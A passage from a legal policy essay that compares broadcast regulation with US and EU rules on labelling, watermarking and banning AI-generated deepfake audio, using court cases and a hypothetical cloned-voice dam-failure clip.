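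The protection does not block federal criminal law, and Congress could amend it. It also covers only material that somebody else provided. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider, so a company whose software generated a cloned voice may not be protected.

California appealed on 19 September 2025. The two sides filed their main briefs in January and March 2026, and the appeals court does not seem to have ruled. California has agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any service that Section 230 covers. Mendez did not decide whether that law also violates the First Amendment.

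### Lies that the Constitution protects

The ban on speakers failed under the First Amendment, and the main precedent was *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely claimed at a public meeting to hold the Medal of Honor, which was a crime under federal law. Six justices voted to strike the law down. Four of them said that speech does not lose its protection merely because it is false, and that the usual remedy for false speech is true speech.

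Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for himself and Justice Elena Kagan, applied a milder test. He observed that valid laws against lying tend to be limited to lies that cause specific harm. His examples included the FCC's hoax rule, which punishes a false report only if it does actual harm.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Mendez of the federal court for the Eastern District of California found that AB 2839 lacked this kind of limit. The law punished fakes that were "reasonably likely" to do harm, whether or not they did any. It applied only to harmful portrayals, so a fake that flattered a candidate was legal. It also treated candidates and broadcasters more leniently than satirists. That difference came partly from the federal ban on censoring candidates' advertisements, so a state may have trouble avoiding it in a single law that covers every medium.

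Because the law singled out speech by topic, viewpoint and speaker, it had to pass strict scrutiny. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, citing the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire as evidence, but found that the state had not shown that milder measures would fail. Defamation and privacy law already protect people harmed by a fake, and anyone can publish a correction. California's expert testified that deepfakes spread too fast for corrections to catch up, but Mendez was persuaded by the plaintiffs' expert, who pointed to the notes that users add to misleading posts.

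Corrections work less well just before a vote. The Biden calls went out two days before the primary, to private telephones where nobody could attach a note. Mendez suggested narrower laws that might survive. California could ban false speech that actually causes interference with voters, or provably false statements about when, where and how to vote. It could also allow only the harmed candidates to sue.

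The order barred California from enforcing AB 2839 against the plaintiffs, but not against anyone else. Another satirist would have to sue separately, though the court's reasoning would probably still apply.

### When a government may require a label

California argued that satirists could add the label. Whether a government may require a label depends heavily on the type of speech. The more permissive standard comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without saying that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require that information because a business has little constitutional interest in withholding plain facts about its services. Such a requirement must cover only uncontroversial facts, reasonably relate to preventing deception, and not be unduly burdensome.

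*Zauderer* applies to commercial speech. For political satire, Mendez required strict scrutiny even for a factual label. California had compared its label to the notices identifying who paid for a campaign advertisement, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2010. Mendez thought satire was too different, because a compulsory disclaimer changes the work and, in his words, "would kill the joke". He also found the label unduly burdensome because, at the required size, it would have filled the whole screen in many of the videos.

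The spoken label for audio came closer to surviving. When Mendez first blocked the law in October 2024, he suggested that this part might stand on its own. He rejected it in 2025 because it applied only to candidates who portrayed themselves. He similarly criticized the satire label for requiring a notice on a humorous fake but not on a malicious one. This was partly because the law banned malicious fakes outright, so once the ban fell, the remaining labels covered only the less dangerous material.

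The September 2026 ruling also went against Montana's labelling law, which requires disclaimers on negative political advertisements that contain AI-generated material, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Requiring labels only on negative advertisements raises the same viewpoint problem as California's ban on harmful fakes.

### A ban, a label or a watermark

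A ban on harmful fakes is probably constitutional in any medium if it is about as narrow as the hoax rule. A state could punish a radio station or website owner who knowingly circulated the fake evacuation order attributed to the mayor and caused crashes or tied up the police. A law against lies about voting procedure might also have covered the Biden message, which implied that people who voted in the primary could not vote in November. A ban on fakes that merely damage a candidate would probably be struck down, and *Red Lion* is unlikely to save one aimed at stations, since the case concerned a right of reply. Section 230 would stop a state from making platforms enforce even a narrow ban against their users.

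Whether a government can require labels depends more on the medium. A state could probably require a short notice on a cloned voice that sells cold remedies, because *Zauderer* covers advertising for products. It would struggle to require the same notice on a political parody online. The law has required stations to make certain announcements since 1927, and in 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC's foreign-sponsorship rule partly because broadcasters use public airwaves. For that reason, the FCC's 2024 proposal on AI in political advertisements would have had a better chance of surviving a challenge than California's law, although no court has tested it. A state that orders a platform to add labels must also contend with Section 230. This question will arise for California's AI Transparency Act in January 2027, when it begins to require large platforms to show users a file's provenance data.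 The Act's defenders can argue that displaying data already in the file is not editing, but Mendez's reasoning about labels suggests otherwise.

A watermark may be the easiest of the three to defend. The duty falls on the developer, which is selling a product, and the mark is inaudible, so it neither interrupts a satirist nor uses up airtime. The fact that AI generated a recording is also factual information, which helps under *Zauderer*. A case about a different disclosure offers some support for this view. A district court declined to block a California law requiring AI companies to disclose what they used to train their models, and the state is now defending that decision against the AI company xAI in the appeals court, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

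The comparison is imperfect, because a notice about training data appears on a company's website, while a watermark is embedded in a recording that may be somebody's political speech. A court might treat the watermark as a compelled statement by the user. That objection would be stronger if the mark identified the user, since the Supreme Court protected anonymous political leaflets in 1995. California's requirement avoids that stronger objection for now, because the mark identifies the company, the system and the time, but not the person who typed the script.

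## Which features of the broadcast regime would carry over

A labelling rule can be constitutional and still fail because it relies on something only broadcasting has. The table lists nine features of the broadcast regime, a case that illustrates each, and the condition each depends on. The last three columns show whether that condition holds for AI developers, deployers and platforms.

| Feature | Broadcast case | What it depends on | Developers | Deployers | Platforms |
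|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answerable party | WHBI's lost renewal | A known company controls everything that goes out | Partly: users choose the words | Yes for organisations, no for people at home | Partly: users choose the content |
| Review before airing | The BBC's Gaza documentary | Staff have time to check every item | No | Yes | Only with software |
| Knowledge and harm thresholds | KROQ's murder confession, judged by the 1992 rule | Investigators can prove what the speaker knew and trace the harm | Rarely: a toolmaker seldom knows what a file is for | Yes, if investigators can find them | Only after someone reports the clip |
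| Disclaimers at fixed intervals | *The War of the Worlds* | The programme reaches listeners uncut | No | For the first copy only | Can label each copy they host |
| Reserved signals | Viacom's film trailer | The signal has a fixed form and few innocent uses | Yes for alert tones, no for voices | Yes for alert tones, no for voices | Yes for alert tones, no for voices |
| Duty to ask suppliers | The foreign-sponsorship rule | The supplier is known and risks something by lying | Partly: business customers | Yes for hired producers | Partly: accounts may carry false names |
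| Public records | Stations' online political files | Someone can list what went out and who supplied it | Partly: customers expect privacy | Yes | Yes for public posts |
| Graduated fines | ESPN's repeat violations | Regulators can count violations and collect the money | Yes for companies | Yes for companies, doubtful for individuals | Yes |
| Licence renewal as leverage | Sinclair's settlement | The company needs permission to continue | No | No | No |

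Licence renewal would carry over least well, because toolmakers and platforms have no broadcast licence to lose. When Ofcom revoked the licence of Iman FM, a community station, in July 2017 over material likely to encourage crime, the station had to stop broadcasting.

American AI developers came closest to that position in June 2026. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Concarella (2026), in *Osservatorio*, describes these measures as prior government control of frontier models, and an October article in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. But the government was using security powers over the most capable models, and it would probably never use them on a voice generator that runs on a laptop.

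Fines would carry over much better. For a small company, the EU's limit is the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). A start-up with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €60,000, roughly what the FCC can fine a station for one violation. Authorities can also consider whether the company was negligent, cooperated and followed the code of practice. Fines don't depend on the offender holding a licence, but the offender must be able to pay and be within a court's reach. Steve Kramer, who organised the fake Biden calls, has refused to pay his fine.

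Public records would also work without a licence. The British regulator Ofcom calls publishing its decisions its main enforcement tool in *Addressing harmful online content* (2018). Every fortnight it publishes the outcome of every complaint, with the reasons for each breach it finds. Ofcom also complains in the paper that platforms publish too little about how they handle harmful content, and in forms too inconsistent to compare. Indicator had to post its own test files to learn how often platforms label AI content. A law could require platforms to publish how many recordings they labelled, on what evidence, and how many labels they later withdrew.

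Review before airing is harder to apply to online platforms. Many platforms neither create nor commission what their users see, and they usually publish a post as soon as the user submits it. Ofcom therefore suggested in 2018 that online regulation should concentrate on how well and how quickly platforms act. It took that approach when it began to regulate video-sharing services, and explained in 2021 that its role, unlike in broadcasting, was "not to assess individual videos".

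A regulator could fault a platform for having no working way to find synthetic audio, without holding it responsible for every clip it missed. Broadcast law offers a similar example: WHBI's owner got into trouble for having no working way of knowing what the station aired, not for failing to check every item.

### A false dam failure on the radio

In a fuller version of the invented example, a 40-second clip uses a clone of the mayor's voice to announce a dam failure. Its maker emails the clip to the local radio station, posing as the mayor's office.

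When the clip arrives at 5 pm, only the sender knows it is fake. The producer could check by calling the mayor's office, or perhaps by running the clip through a toolmaker's detector. No American hoax or sponsorship rule requires either check, since nobody has offered the station anything for airing the clip.

At 5.10 the station broadcasts the recording, and cars crash on the road out of town. The station does not break the American hoax rule, because it does not know the recording is false.

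A British station would be in more difficulty. During a live programme in March 2017, *Channel 4 News* named the wrong person as the Westminster attacker. Ofcom considered the pressure of breaking news, but held that a story of such public interest needed greater accuracy. It found a breach and made Channel 4 broadcast a statement of the findings, even though the channel had already taken steps to correct the error.

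At 5.20 the mayor's office calls to say the clip is fake. The station can no longer plead ignorance if it plays the clip again, but it can undo some of the damage. Everyone who heard the announcement was tuned to that station, and many are in their cars with the radio on, so a correction at 5.21 would reach much of the same audience. Afterwards, a regulator would know which company to ask about each of these decisions.

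### The same clip online

In the second version, someone at home in the EU makes the clip with a commercial voice tool and posts it on a large platform, perhaps as a joke, with a caption saying it is AI-generated. The table shows what happens to the clip next.

| Step | Who knows it is fake | Who could disclose it | Duty under EU law | What is still attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maker generates the clip | The maker; the toolmaker can know only that its system produced the sound | Both | The toolmaker must mark the file; the maker has no labelling duty under the AI Act | Watermark and signed metadata |
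| The maker uploads it | The maker and anyone who reads the caption | The maker and the platform | The platform must reduce serious risks, but need not label every deepfake | Watermark, caption, and metadata if the platform keeps it |
| A stranger downloads it and cuts it to ten seconds | Perhaps only the maker, if the stranger missed the caption | The stranger, if they know | None under the AI Act | Probably the watermark |
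| The stranger sends it to a neighbourhood chat, and members re-share it | Nobody in the group | Software on their phones, if it can read the watermark | None under the AI Act | The watermark, if it survives compression |

By the last step, the neighbours have a realistic voice, an urgent message and no caption. Few of the people who saw the caption on the platform are the ones who now need it. A correction on the platform would not reach the chat group either, and nobody has a list of the groups that received the clip.

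The watermark helps only if somebody looks for it. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats the toolmaker as having informed people in time if its detector gives a clear answer when someone decides to check. A neighbour who believes a flood is coming will probably flee without checking. The Commission prefers detectors that work on a person's own device, which would let a phone check a clip in a private chat without sending it anywhere. But Article 50 does not require phone makers or messaging services to build in such a check.

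Toolmakers also partly judge for themselves how well their marks last. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that there are no widely accepted benchmarks yet, so providers will rely on internal tests at first.

The first cut would have removed a spoken disclaimer at the start, and repeating it at fixed intervals would hardly help. If a notice takes three seconds, a new one must start every seven seconds to guarantee that any ten-second excerpt contains a complete one, so notices would fill 43% of the recording. The FCC's example of an announcement every fifteen minutes suited radio because someone who tuned in late could keep listening until the next one.

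French criminal law covers some people whom Article 50 leaves out. According to DLA Piper, it punishes spreading AI-generated content that represents an identifiable person's words without consent, unless the artificial origin is obvious or disclosed. A maker who captioned the clip as AI-generated would probably have a defence. Someone who forwarded it without the caption is more exposed, though a prosecutor would presumably have to prove that they knew it was AI-generated.

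Article 50 may not protect listeners even if a professional made the clip. An emergency-planning firm could clone the mayor's voice for a staff exercise. Staff who knew it was an exercise would not mistake the recording for a real announcement, so it may not count as a deepfake or need a label. The European Commission does not expect deployers to allow for third parties spreading content beyond its foreseeable audience. If an employee then leaked ten seconds of the recording, the public would hear an unlabelled fake even though the firm and its toolmaker had both obeyed Article 50.

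### One wrong label in a thousand

Platforms could search for synthetic audio themselves, as Chinese platforms must, instead of relying on marks and captions. Suppose again, for illustration, that people upload 100,000 human-made recordings a day and that a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or 100.

How far listeners can trust a label depends on how many uploads are synthetic. If a detector wrongly labels 100 genuine uploads a day and catches 90% of 1,000 synthetic ones, it applies 900 correct labels and 100 wrong ones, so one label in ten is wrong. If there are only 100 synthetic uploads a day, the same detector applies 90 correct labels and 100 wrong ones, so more than half of its labels are wrong.

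A large platform could handle correcting these mistakes, which would take 50 hours of staff time a day if every mislabelled uploader appealed and each appeal took half an hour. Mislabelling an urgent recording is a greater danger. If the dam really did fail and the detector flagged the mayor's genuine warning, some people might stay at home because of the label. Broadcasting has no close equivalent to this mistake, because an announcer who introduces a live speaker knows whether a person is in the studio.

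A regulator could not check the labels one by one. In 2018 Ofcom cited a figure of 400 hours of video uploaded to YouTube every minute. That is 576,000 hours a day, as much as 24,000 stations broadcasting around the clock. Ofcom concluded that an outside regulator could not practically hear appeals over individual items online, but could make sure that platforms handled appeals fairly.

### Few companies to regulate

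The best argument for the broadcast analogy is that a few large, well-known companies supply the popular tools and run the biggest platforms. In 1938 the FCC's chairman could meet the heads of the national radio networks and get promises about fake news bulletins. A regulator today could do much the same with Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which have signed the EU code. It would not need a licensing system to identify these companies, and the EU already fines them without one.

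According to the European Commission, about half the code's signatories are small, recently founded companies, so the field extends beyond the largest firms. Even so, a duty on the main firms would cover much of the synthetic audio that ordinary users make and hear.

Some scholars and policy writers argue that platforms should have public duties like those of broadcasters. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Case for the Digital Platform Act* (2019) compares the rise of platforms with the arrival of the telephone and radio, which raised similar questions about what new networks owed the public. Napoli and Graf's *Social media platforms as public trustees* (2022) asks whether the trustee model of broadcasting, and the kind of disinformation rules that came with it, could apply to social media. An article on the Benton Institute's *Philip Napoli* page argues that platform giants should meet the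 public interest standard "just like broadcast media".

These writers need a substitute for scarce frequencies, the traditional American justification for broadcasters' duties. In *Revisiting the Rationales for Media Regulation*, Napoli and Graf (2021) propose the combined data of social media users. They argue that this data may deserve treatment as a public resource, so that companies would owe public service in return for using it, as stations do for using the spectrum. But the government chooses who gets a frequency and excludes everyone else, whereas it does not hand out user data, and several platforms can hold data about the same person at once.

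Trouillard (2024) argues that scarcity was never the whole justification for imposing duties on broadcasters. In this view, the legal entitlements that came with a licence also made those duties possible, and platforms have entitlements too, including Section 230's protection from liability. This is a closer parallel, because Congress granted the protection and could attach conditions to it. However, the protection also covers small forums and anyone else who hosts other people's posts, so Congress would have to decide which hosts the conditions applied to. Courts would also have to accept that the conditions did not penalise speech.

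O'Donnell (2021) argues instead that existing criminal and civil liability does not deter the people who make deepfakes, and proposes using federal regulatory powers to hold platforms liable for deepfake videos. Kramer's unpaid fine offers some support. But a platform fined for every fake it missed would have good reason to remove parodies as well.

### Open models, anonymous uploaders and no editor

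The main argument against the analogy is that the person most likely to cause harm can avoid every company on the list. Article 50 still applies to providers who release a voice tool as open source, but the European Commission distinguishes a complete AI system from a component such as a model. People who publish only a model have no marking duty, although the Commission encourages them to mark.

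The maker of the dam clip could therefore download an open voice model, run it at home and upload the result under a false name. Article 50 does not bind private users or hosting platforms either, so nobody involved would have broken it, and there may be no watermark for a phone or newsroom to find. If the clip had aired on radio, there would at least be a licensee to question.

In comments on the FCC's political-advertising proposal, the NAB (2024) shared Carr's concern about online advertisements. It argued that the agency has no authority to compel truthful disclosures about deepfakes "across platforms in a manner that would ultimately benefit the public". This gap is real, although the NAB had an obvious interest in pointing it out, since its broadcaster members would bear a cost that their online competitors avoided.

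Platforms lack an editor, but a law could let them publish at once and require a check before they recommend a recording to a large audience. Most uploads reach few people, so most would not need the check. Ofcom points out that platforms' algorithms affect what users see, and Deezer already keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations. The check would work something like an editor's decision for the clips that spread most widely on a platform, but it would not cover clips that spread from one private chat to another.

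How much the gaps matter depends on who is causing the harm. Most of the companies that the FCC fined over alert tones were careless and did not mean to deceive anyone. Duties on toolmakers, professional users and platforms would reach their counterparts today, such as an advertiser who uses an undisclosed voice clone or a publisher who forgets to label a synthetic newsreader. Someone who fakes a dam failure with an open model is more like the intruders who broke into stations' alert systems. Fines on the stations did not deter them. Investigators would have to trace the sender through account and network records, much as they did with the New Hampshire calls.
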